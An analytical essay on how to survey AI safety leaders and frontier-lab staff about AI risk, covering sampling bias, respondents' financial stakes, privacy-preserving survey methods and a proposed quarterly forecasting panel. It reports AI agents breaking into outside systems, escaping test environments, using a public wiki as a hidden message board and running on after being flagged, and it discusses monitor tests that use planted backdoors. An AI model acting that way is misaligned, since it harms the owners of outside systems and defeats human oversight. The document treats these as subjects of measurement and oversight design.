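Two recent surveys show how hard it is to say whom a group of experts represents. In February 2026, the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk surveyed AI safety leaders who planned to attend and published the answers of the 59 who consented. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%. The median date for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence, defined as AI able to automate over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, was 2033.

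People who expect general intelligence soon have more reason to work on its dangers, so safety leaders are likely to give earlier dates in a survey than AI researchers in general. AI Impacts' respondents put the 50% date for machines that can do every task at 2047. Selection probably accounts for part of the 14-year difference, but the AI Impacts survey was also more than two years older and used a harder milestone.

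The main dispute was over priorities. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more work on the risk that a person or group would use AI to seize power. A critic argued that the organisers had invited people partly for their outlook, given them essays that promoted this concern, and presented the poll as agreement among the field's leaders. The critic's rough estimate was that the invitees represented 30% of thinking on the subject.

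The organiser replied that attendees had voted for the essays that became prominent, and that many had probably answered before reading them. The organiser didn't have complete data on this, but knowing when each person answered would have helped settle it.

Another critic thought the summit was too big, because only a few people in each school of thought are really leaders and the survey mixed their answers with those of less influential attendees. The two critics would have chosen different people because they had different populations in mind. Nobody has a list of AI safety leaders from which to draw a random sample, or known population totals for weighting the answers.

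The other survey is part of the AI Risk Barometer, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, asked practitioners and other experts more than 70 questions. They found participants through professional contacts, then asked them to suggest others. They sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys. Among respondents, 87% had worked for the US government and 93% had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy.

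A large sample reduces chance error but not bias. The report's foreword treats sample size as protection against bias, though its methods section warns that the survey may overrepresent people who consider AI an important policy issue. Of those who answered, 87% put the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 10% or more. If all 111 respondents answered this question, the true share among the 350 people invited could be anywhere from 28% to 96%, depending on the views of those who didn't respond.

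The survey's dates, 30 April to 15 July 2026, also matter. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili's remark at the launch event that the survey opened just after the news of Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing, Anthropic's software-security programme. It closed just before OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so no respondent could have taken that incident into account.

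News also broke while the survey was open, including the launch of Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Early and late answers could differ because of the news or because people who reply late were less interested from the start, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of the news. A staff survey that stays open for only a few days would largely avoid this problem, and repeating it with the same people would show more clearly how opinion changed after a major event.

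### When informed people are worth more than representative ones

Defenders of such surveys can reply that a forecast doesn't need a representative sample. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) gives the example of asking everyone in France for India's gross domestic product. The sample would be complete, but the average answer would probably be wildly wrong. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who worked on the national security survey, valued it because its respondents were experienced people whom the institute had found very difficult to reach.

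Whether informed people forecast better as a group depends on how much each one knows and how closely they agree. Broomell and Budescu discuss a formula by the psychologist Robin Hogarth that combines the two. Let v be the correlation between a typical person's forecasts and what happens, and c the average correlation between different people's forecasts. The correlation between the group's average forecast and what happens is then:

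v × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)c))

The next table applies it to three invented groups.

| Group | v | c | Five people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company staff | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Outsiders with varied sources | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Outsiders who read the same news | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Five staff members do slightly better than five outsiders with varied sources, but 100 of those outsiders do much better than 100 staff. If the outsiders all follow the same news, the staff do better at either size. Hogarth also found that adding people who lower the average correlation can help more than adding those with the best individual records. A staff survey might therefore gain more from a few outside experts than from another 50 engineers.

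The defenders' reply is strongest for questions about things that staff can see and outsiders can't, such as how an unreleased model performs in internal tests. It is weaker for questions about regulation or the economy, where an engineer may know no more than anyone else who reads the news. Industry experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel made much the same forecasts as the other experts, so working in AI doesn't guarantee a distinctive view of the future.

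People can also know a subject without being able to state probabilities about it. The national security survey asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of certain AI milestones. Seventeen people gave years in an impossible order, and two more had apparently reversed the labels.

When a company uses a survey to describe its staff, the respondents' expertise doesn't make up for an unrepresentative sample. If the company announces that most employees consider a model's safeguards adequate, readers need to know that the respondents represent the employees as a whole.

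### When results identify people

Small groups make it hard to keep answers confidential. If a company publishes results by team and all three members of a team say the safeguards are inadequate, anyone who knows who is on the team knows what each of them said. Organisers can reduce this risk by withholding results for groups below a minimum size. But if they withhold only one team's results and publish the company total, readers can work out the missing figures by subtraction, so organisers would have to withhold a second team's results as well.

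Breaking the answers down further leaves little to publish. Sixty respondents split across five teams and three levels of seniority form 15 groups averaging four people each. If the organisers publish results only for groups of at least ten, they must withhold nearly all of these. They may have to withhold the answers of a small team that tests for dangerous capabilities, although its members may be the best-informed people in the company.

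Repeating a survey can also expose individual answers, even when each quarter's results might be safe to publish alone. Suppose 3 of a team's 12 members say in March that a serious incident is likely, and 2 of 11 say so in June. If one person left in between and nobody joined, colleagues will guess that the person who left was one of the three.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues promised their respondents confidentiality and released only combined results and some unattributed quotations. Some participants were former under secretaries and retired generals, whom readers might have recognised from a few career details. As a result, outsiders can't reweight the answers or examine them by date. Confidentiality is harder to protect at an AI company that wants to score its employees' forecasts, because somebody has to keep a record that links each person's answers from one quarter to the next.

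## What fails when respondents have a stake in the answer?

Households gain nothing by telling Michigan's interviewers that they expect a bad year, but an AI company's engineers may gain or lose a great deal from a survey's result. They may own shares in the company, need it to sponsor a work visa, or hope that alarming figures will persuade governments to act. Any of these can make an engineer's answer differ from what they believe, and polling more colleagues with the same interest won't remove the error.

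### Shares, jobs and the wish for a slowdown

AI companies pay technical staff partly in shares, and two of the largest are preparing to go public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. Anthropic filed confidentially in June to go public. According to Fortune, its seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. This reduces the founders' stake in the share price but not their employees'.

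An employee who holds shares gains if investors expect capable models and few accidents, so she has a reason to give early dates for capability milestones and low probabilities for incidents. A colleague who wants a slowdown has a reason to overstate the chance of incidents and also to give early dates, because fast progress makes a slowdown look more urgent. Averaging their answers may, by luck, partly cancel their biases about incidents, but it won't correct the capability dates, because both employees are biased toward early ones.

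Fear of losing their jobs also puts pressure on respondents. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for researchers to pledge jointly to stop work, notes that a worker on an H-1B visa who loses a job has 60 days to find a new sponsor. It cites an estimate that about two-thirds of the top AI talent in the United States studied elsewhere, though some of them now have permanent residence or citizenship. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

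Staff also owe their employer confidentiality, which conflicts with the survey's purpose. If their median estimate of the chance that a model will pass a named test by June jumps from 20% to 95% in one quarter, competitors and investors can infer that an unreleased model has done well. Better-informed forecasts reveal more, and a company about to sell shares has a particular reason to control such information.

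It isn't always obvious which answer would please the employer. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the industry must improve its models more slowly. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind broadly agreed. At a company whose chief executive has called for a slower pace, an alarmed answer may be the safe one. If a quarterly index of concern rose after such an essay, readers couldn't tell whether staff had become more worried or had learned what management wanted to hear.

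There is little direct evidence of how much these interests affect answers. A survey covered by Tech Brew (2025) found that 25% of AI industry workers thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics who study AI agreed with the public. The gap fits the industry's interest but is only five points, and people who already held that view may have been more willing to join the industry.

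### What the July statement can measure

In July 2026, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It had more than 1,200 signatories within about a day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and more than 1,300 by September. The statement does not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

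The list of signatories recorded only agreement, because employees who disagreed had nothing to sign. Under the Conference Board's method, its relative value would be 100% whether the rest of the staff agreed, objected or had never heard of the statement, so the list can't establish the "strong consensus" that Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, saw in it.

The signatures also don't show which company's staff were most concerned. A GitHub user copied the list on 28 July, when it had 1,134 signatories (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Of these, 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. Google and Meta employ far more people than Anthropic, but most of their staff don't build frontier models, and nobody has published how many employees saw the statement. Some signatories weren't technical staff, including a recruiter, an account executive and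 a content producer.

The list is more useful as evidence about the fear of being named. On 28 July, 267 signatories (24%) were anonymous, even though Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta had signed openly. Some may have worried about managers, others about strangers online or a visa application. If a quarter of the people who agree with their leaders want anonymity, the share is probably higher among those who disagree.

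A more recent article, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This figure measures preferences rather than forecasts, and it groups together people who want quite different policies. Researchers in general may also disagree with the staff of frontier developers. Still, if support for a slowdown is anywhere near as common among those staff, many of them would have a motive to overstate risk in a survey that governments read.

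Organisers could ask about policy separately and check whether supporters of a slowdown give higher probabilities of disaster. They probably would, but that wouldn't prove exaggeration, because someone who sincerely believes disaster is likely has a good reason to want a slowdown.

Respondents also react to what they think the organisers want. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey after reading the questions, many of which he thought came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Similarly, a questionnaire from an AI company's safety team could put off sceptics, and one from its investor-relations department could put off people who are worried.

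### The public estimates of September

On 7 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Common Dreams reported his claim that many colleagues privately feared superhuman systems could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and gave his own estimate of the risk.

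Other current and former insiders have given figures. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Amodei's figure comes from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

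| Person | Estimate | Event | Period and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Nanda | At least 10% | Human extinction | None given |
| Irving | About 50% | Human extinction | None given |
| Williams (as reported) | 70% | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |

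An average of these figures would be meaningless because the events, periods and conditions differ. They also overrepresent high estimates, since an engineer who puts the risk at 0.1% doesn't make headlines. Williams's 70% applies only if there is no regulation or slowdown. If he thought there was a 50% chance of either, and that either would cut the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be 40% (0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10%). A person who wants governments to act has a reason to give the higher, conditional figure, and a hurried reader is likely to overlook the condition.

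Some critics thought Hubinger's post was fear marketing, meant to make Anthropic's product look powerful weeks before the company's share sale. That doesn't explain Coxon's warning well, since he was leaving and criticised both companies. It fits Hubinger's only partly, because he also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which is unlikely to appeal to investors. Both men may have been sincere, but sincere estimates can still be badly calibrated, and estimates of extinction risk can't be checked against a record of past extinctions.

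Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This was his impression of his industry, not a survey finding. If shares were the main influence on what people say, senior staff should sound calmer, because they usually own more shares. But senior staff may also feel safer speaking out, and people who joined Anthropic early chose a company founded on worries about safety.

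*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a report for the US government on safety concerns inside AI companies. CNN reported that some of the employees the report's writers spoke to privately put the chance of an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" during 2024 at between 4% and 20%. The writers warned that these informal estimates were probably biased. No such incident occurred, which gives the lowest estimate a squared error of 0.0016 and the highest one of 0.04, but one year without an incident is weak evidence against either estimate.

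### How insiders at other companies have done

Economists have long studied forecasts by corporate insiders. Each quarter, Duke University asked American chief financial officers what return they expected from the S&P 500 share index over the next year. It also asked for a low figure that the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. If the officers had judged their uncertainty accurately, the return would have fallen between the two figures about 80% of the time. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, examined more than 13,300 of these forecasts over ten years and found that the return did so only 36% of the time.

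This test was smaller than the number of forecasts suggests, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same return. There were only about 40 rounds, and the years they covered overlapped. Even so, 36% is far below 80%. Presumably few finance chiefs expected their answers to affect the stock market, so overconfidence is a better explanation than self-interest. An AI company could therefore remove every incentive to mislead and still get ranges that are far too narrow.

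Companies have also run internal prediction markets, in which employees trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 70 cents, the price implies a roughly 70% chance of the event. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and a third, unnamed company. The markets' forecasts had mean squared errors up to 25% lower than those of the companies' own experts, even though there were few traders and some had a stake in the outcome.

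Google's prediction markets were too optimistic about the company. In an earlier paper, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that new employees tended to take the optimistic side, and that the optimistic bias was stronger on days when Google's share price was rising. Staff who sat within a few feet of each other also tended to make similar trades. These effects could all appear in a survey of an AI company's staff, particularly if the company is hiring quickly and selling shares at the time.

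A market can partly correct these biases because sceptics can keep betting until the price moves, whereas in a survey each respondent gives only one answer. At the three companies, experienced and successful traders bet against the biases, which generally shrank over time.

NASA's engineers and managers disagreed widely about the risk of flying the space shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of *Challenger* in 1986. In his appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that with a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

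Feynman collected these figures after the accident, so later flights are a fairer test. NASA flew 110 more missions and lost one, *Columbia*, in 2003. The chance of at least one loss in 110 flights is 67% at the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, and about 0.1% at the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. The engineers' estimate was far better, but self-interest can't fully explain the managers' error, because they worked further from the hardware as well as having a schedule to defend. Marks describes the opposite pattern at AI companies, where leaders are more worried than staff, so survey designers shouldn't assume that either group is the honest one.

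### Why paying for accuracy doesn't remove the bias

Paying staff for accurate forecasts would not fully remove these biases. If the bonus is based on the Brier score, an employee with no other stake in the answer does best by reporting exactly what she believes. An outside stake changes her best answer by an amount that is easy to calculate.

Let p be the probability she believes and q the one she reports. The organisers start with a fixed bonus and deduct k dollars times her squared error. She also gains s dollars from outside the survey for each unit by which her report rises, so s is what she would gain by moving it from 0% to 100%. If she benefits from a low figure, s is negative. Her expected squared error is:

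p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Leaving out the fixed bonus, her expected gain is:

sq − k(q − p)² − kp(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on her report. The rest is greatest where its slope is zero, which means s − 2k(q − p) = 0, so her best report is:

q = p + s / (2k)

If this falls below 0 or above 1, she reports 0 or 1.

Suppose an engineer owns $2 million of shares and believes there is a 10% chance of a serious incident this year. She thinks that raising the published average from 0% to 100% would cut the share price by a tenth and cost her $200,000. With 200 respondents, raising her own answer from 0% to 100% would cost her only 1/200 of that, so s is −$1,000. The table shows what she should report if she cares only about money.

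| Deduction for the largest possible error (k) | Change from her belief | Her best report |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −50 points | 0% |
| $10,000 | −5 points | 5% |
| $50,000 | −1 point | 9% |

The fixed bonus has to be at least k so that nobody ends up owing money. At $50,000 for each of 200 people, a single question could cost the organisers $10 million. A colleague who wants a slowdown might have an s of +$400, meaning he would give up $400 to move his answer from 0% to 100%. If he also believes 10%, he would report 30% when k is $1,000. The organisers can't correct for either bias because they don't know anyone's s.

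The financial motive weakens as the survey grows, since each answer has less effect on the average. With 16 respondents, the engineer's s would be −$12,500. But a wish to please a manager or to protest doesn't depend on how many others reply.

Paying respondents for accuracy can give them a new stake in the outcome. An engineer who has given a launch a 10% chance by June earns a larger bonus if she helps delay it past June. Payment doesn't work at all for questions about extinction, because the organisers can pay only if people survive. Someone who cares only about the bonus should therefore report 0% whatever she believes.

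### Hiding individual answers with a die

Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, protects people who are afraid to answer. In one common version, each employee privately rolls a die before answering a question such as "Have you held back a safety concern in the past year?" She answers "yes" if she rolls a 1, "no" if she rolls a 6, and truthfully on any other roll. Nobody who sees a "yes" can be sure that she has held anything back.

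The organisers can still estimate the true share, π, because the expected share saying "yes" is 1/6 + (2/3)π. With 200 respondents and a true share of 30%, about 73 people, or 36.7%, will say "yes". Subtracting 1/6 and dividing by 2/3 gives back the 30%.

The die adds noise, which makes the estimate less precise. A version with coins better hides each person's true answer but makes the estimate even less precise. Each person tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" or "no" according to the second toss. The table compares the methods for 200 respondents, before any correction for a small population.

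| Method | Standard error | Direct answers needed for the same precision | Chance that someone who says "yes" really has held back a concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, all truthful | 3.2 points | 200 | 100% |
| Die | 5.1 points | 80 | 68% |
| Coins | 6.9 points | 44 | 56% |

Protecting respondents' privacy therefore reduces the effective sample size by more than half with the die and by more than three-quarters with the coins. The loss is greater in a small company. If all 200 employees answered a direct question truthfully, there would be no sampling error, but if they all used the die, the standard error would be about 4 points. For a group of 16, the size of Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6, the standard error with the die would be 18 points. If nobody in the group said "yes", the formula would give an estimate of −25%.

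The protection is also only partial. If a manager knew that 30% of employees had held back a concern, learning that a given employee said "yes" would raise the chance that she was one of them from 30% to 68%. Some people will refuse to say "yes" for that reason, even when the roll requires it. If a quarter of those who roll a 1 say "no" instead, the survey's estimate drops from 30% to 24%.

Randomised response has nevertheless improved honesty in other surveys. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues (2005) combined six studies in which researchers already knew the true answers. On average, 38% of answers were wrong with randomised response and 49% with other methods. The gain is modest, and an employee who lies to protect her shares can lie just as easily after rolling a die. Because the method hides individual answers, researchers also can't score each person's forecasts.

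### Prelec's truth serum

In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), the economist Drazen Prelec proposed a way to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers. Each person answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer it. An answer earns points if it is more common than people predicted. The method relies on people's tendency to think an opinion is more widespread if they hold it themselves, which leads each person to expect their own opinion to be more common than the group predicts.

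The score for an answer is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric average of its predicted shares. A second score rewards accurate predictions. Suppose engineers are asked whether a model's safeguards are adequate. Those who think the safeguards are inadequate predict that 35% of colleagues will agree with them, while those who think they are adequate predict that only 20% will say "inadequate". If each group also knows what the other predicts, its members can work out how many points each answer should earn.

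| What the engineer believes | Expected points for "inadequate" | Expected points for "adequate" |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are inadequate | +0.36 | −0.13 |
| Safeguards are adequate | −0.11 | +0.04 |

Both expect to do better by telling the truth. Suppose 40% then answer "inadequate". The average prediction for that answer was 25%, so it scores ln(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47. "Adequate" scores about −0.20, because 60% chose it when the average prediction was 74%. The gap between 25% and 40% also shows an organiser that more people are worried than their colleagues realise.

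Prelec's proof requires a large group whose members start from the same assumptions, treat their own opinions as evidence about other people's, and expect everyone else to answer honestly. Colleagues could defeat the method by agreeing in advance on a reassuring answer. An outside stake could also defeat it. If a point is worth $100, the worried engineer earns only about $50 more by answering honestly (+0.36) than by saying "adequate" (−0.13). She would do better to lie if saying "adequate" brought her more than that in share value or goodwill.

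John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) tested the truth serum on professionals with something to hide, asking more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices. Some were told that a donation to a charity of their choice would depend on how truthful their answers were, as scored by the truth serum. In that group 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of those without the incentive. Admissions of stopping data collection early rose from 15.6% to 22.5%, but for several other practices the difference was small. The psychologists answered anonymously and had no shares whose value depended on the result.

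### When the index triggers obligations

Each of these incentives becomes stronger if the result has consequences. Suppose a company must stop releasing new models if its staff's average estimate of the chance of a serious incident exceeds 10%. The average among its 200 employees is 9.5%. Two employees who believe the chance is 5% could trigger the rule by answering 100%, since each would raise the average by almost half a percentage point.

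A rule based on the median would be harder to manipulate. If 90 of the 200 already answer above 10%, 11 more would have to do so to push the median above 10%. But colleagues can organise, and they would know exactly what figure their answers had to exceed. Someone who believes the risk is 9% would need to exaggerate only slightly to count as much as someone who is truly alarmed.

Management can also influence the result. It could survey teams that are usually optimistic, or schedule the survey just after a successful safety test. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. A manager with a bonus tied to the index might similarly keep worried people off the list of respondents. Rosenbacke and colleagues want decisions about AI systems to be challenged by people whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision going ahead.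 A survey could apply the same rule, but this would exclude many of the engineers who know an unreleased model best.

Obligations also make forecasts harder to score. Suppose an engineer gives a 60% chance of an incident, the rule forces the company to add safeguards, and no incident occurs. Her squared error is 0.36, compared with 0.0025 for a colleague who said 5%, even though she may have been right about the risk without the safeguards. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a similar warning from an essay by OpenAI's Dean Ball, that losing control of AI was "entirely possible if we do not act", which nobody can check if people do act.

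The organisers could ask for the chance of an incident if the company adds no safeguards, and cancel the question if it does. But then the highest forecasts would rarely count, because they would cause the company to act. An index with no consequences would avoid this problem and give people less reason to distort their answers, but also less reason to take the questions seriously.

### What outside pollsters and the law can protect

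An outside organisation can keep individual answers from managers and write neutral questions. It can also prevent a company from contacting only the people whose answers the company finds doubtful, as Anthropic did after its February survey. But these measures don't change what respondents stand to gain from the published result. The organisation may also have its own interests if it needs the company's permission to conduct the next survey.

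The survey also has to confirm that respondents work for the company without revealing who they are. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* concludes that there is probably no risk-free way to verify a work email address. It also says that the survey would probably need approval from an institutional review board, the committee that checks the ethics of research on people. The organisers would then need a university or research institute as a partner. Even if the board required careful handling of the data, an employer could still dismiss someone whose answers leaked.

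California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, forbids developers to punish covered employees for certain disclosures or to use contracts to prevent those disclosures. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

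Most answers to a staff survey would fall outside this protection. The special provisions cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who only makes models faster may not qualify, and contractors don't. The provisions protect disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate the problem, but not to pollsters or journalists. An engineer's estimate of a 30% chance of an incident is also an opinion, which may not count as information about a specific danger.

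An older California law protects employees in any job who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or a superior, but a model can be dangerous without its developer breaking any law. Staff elsewhere, such as Google DeepMind's researchers in London, would generally have to rely on local law.

SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and to give anyone who makes one monthly updates. The channel suits an employee who has seen a particular safeguard fail better than one who has a general forecast. If a survey has a comment box, its organisers should tell employees before they use it that a comment to an outside pollster is not a protected report, and should say where to make one.

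Even a protected employee may find the remedy slow. In court, she must first show that her disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. She can ask a judge for a temporary order, but if she has lost her job and holds an H-1B visa, her 60-day grace period has already started.

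## How would a staff survey be built so that its forecasts could be checked?

A reader of Redwood Research's blog suggested that outsiders write the survey they would like AI companies to run, because the companies may not know what to ask. Like the consumer indices, such a survey could use fixed wording, run on a regular schedule, and ask separately about present and future conditions. But it would publish a separate series for each question instead of a composite, ask for probabilities instead of counting favourable answers, and replace the base period with questions whose answers can later be checked.

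Suppose an outside organisation surveys a fictional AI company. It randomly selects a panel of 60 people from the list of technical staff, with every team represented, and questions them over five days each quarter, starting on 4 January 2027. The dates, thresholds and answers in this example are invented, but figures with a named source are real.

### Seven questions about now and later

Each row of the table pairs a question about the present with one about the future. Panellists answer the question about the future three times, for 31 March, 30 June and 31 December 2027, which are about 3, 6 and 12 months away.

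| Subject | Now | By each future date | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | What is the chance that the company's best model, released or not, would score at least 50% on InnovationEval? | What is the chance that Epoch AI will have published a score of at least 50% for any company's model? | Epoch AI, which runs the test |
| Threshold | What is the chance that one of the company's models already crosses its threshold for automated AI research? | What is the chance that the company will have announced that a model crosses it? | The organisers, from the company's published reports |
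| AI-led research | What share of the company's AI research tasks did AI lead last quarter? | What share will AI lead in the quarter ending on this date? | An outside evaluator, from a sample of tasks |
| Containment failure | What is the chance that a company model broke into an outsider's computer system last quarter, whether or not anyone has disclosed it? | What is the chance that a break-in will have begun after 4 January and become public within 90 days of this date? | The organisers, from public statements |
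| Delayed release | What is the chance that the company is holding back a finished model because of safety tests? | What is the chance that it will have postponed a release by at least 30 days for that reason? | An outside evaluator, from a sealed release schedule |
| Missed flaws | What share of deliberately planted flaws would get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers? | What share will get past them in the test for the quarter ending on this date? | The outside testers who plant them |
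| Response time | How many hours did staff typically take to fix a serious problem last quarter, once a monitor had flagged it? | How many hours will they typically take in the quarter ending on this date? | An outside evaluator, from the company's logs |

Panellists answer four of the questions about the future with only a percent chance. For AI-led research, missed flaws and response time, they give a middle value for each date, a low value that they think the result has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

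A full round therefore requires 46 answers: 12 percentages, 27 values and 7 judgements about the present. Many respondents to METR's survey of technical workers complained of fatigue, and METR would make its next survey shorter. Asking for the 27 values one date at a time, in rotation, would reduce the total to 28 answers.

### Rules for settling the answers

InnovationEval tests whether AI can discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the model has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models achieved 15% of the human researchers' improvement, so a 50% threshold leaves room for progress. Epoch AI will have to choose new papers as models learn about the old one. The rule should therefore accept whichever paper the current official version uses, and cancel the question if Epoch AI withdraws the test.

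A benchmark can also become too easy before a question falls due. Anthropic reports that on one test of reproducing research results, AI systems went from about 20% success in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview managed tasks of "at least" 16 hours, which is near the limit of what METR could measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If a tester can give only a minimum, the rule should count the answer as a yes when that minimum exceeds the threshold.

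For the question about the company's own threshold, the organisers should save the company's definition on the day the survey opens, since Anthropic changed its threshold between two of its surveys. The question could matter soon, because Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic has announced it may soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. A company can also influence the answer, because it decides when to announce that it has crossed the threshold.

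The share of research that AI leads needs the most detailed rule. AI leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level request while people supervise and approve the result. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic calculated its 26% figure for August. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records, sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, and had Claude investigate how much AI contributed. A separate Claude evaluator then assigned the automation levels. A new version of the Claude evaluator might rate the same task higher or lower, so the survey's outside evaluator should re-rate some old tasks each quarter and have people check a sample.

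The survey asks about one company because containment failures are now so common that another one somewhere in the industry is nearly certain, and readers would learn nothing from a forecast of it. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The 90-day wait allows for slow disclosure. Pistillo and colleagues, for example, cite a Fortune report that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about agents that had used a German wiki as a message board.

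If a company hasn't announced a launch date, outsiders can't tell whether the launch was delayed. Before each survey round, the company would therefore give the evaluator a sealed list of planned release dates, and it would record the reason for any change when the change was made. The evaluator would count a delay only if the company had recorded a safety test as a reason.

The test with planted flaws is adapted from a proposal by Pistillo and colleagues, who point out that American airports already test screeners by adding images of fake weapons to live X-rays. The planted flaws might include a backdoor hidden in a code change. AI companies have let outsiders test their monitors this way, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. People and models both behave differently when they suspect a test, so the result will probably understate how many real flaws get through.

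In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A rule that measured only the time until review would have missed most of the delay. The organisers must also set a fixed definition of "serious", or the company could improve its average by flagging trivial problems more often.

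The survey's designers have to set all these rules before the first answer arrives. When Redwood Research judged a claim that AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, it had to choose what to count, and it chose code committed to relevant repositories. People may suspect that any choice made while judging a claim favours one side.

The evaluator also needs the right to publish the answer. In its autumn assessment of Anthropic, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, although the company redacted most of the evidence behind them. The survey could work on the same terms, with the company allowed to redact the evidence but not the answer itself, whether that is yes, no or a number. Suitable evaluators may soon be easier to find. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give evaluators from several organisations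 access to its systems and have them monitor measures such as the AI-led share. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) says the state has also created a framework for certifying independent organisations that review AI models for safety risks.

### Asking again when the date arrives

In the April round, panellists again answer the questions about the present, which now cover the period they forecast in January. Suppose their median forecast was that AI would lead 35% of research tasks by the end of March. In April their median estimate of the share is 45%, and the evaluator finds that it was 38%. The forecast was 3 points too low, which is closer than the April estimate. If the organisers had compared the forecast only with that estimate, they would have concluded that it was 10 points too low.

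METR hopes to survey the same technical workers again and compare the uplift they expected with the uplift they later report. That would show whether their answers are consistent, but not whether either figure is right.

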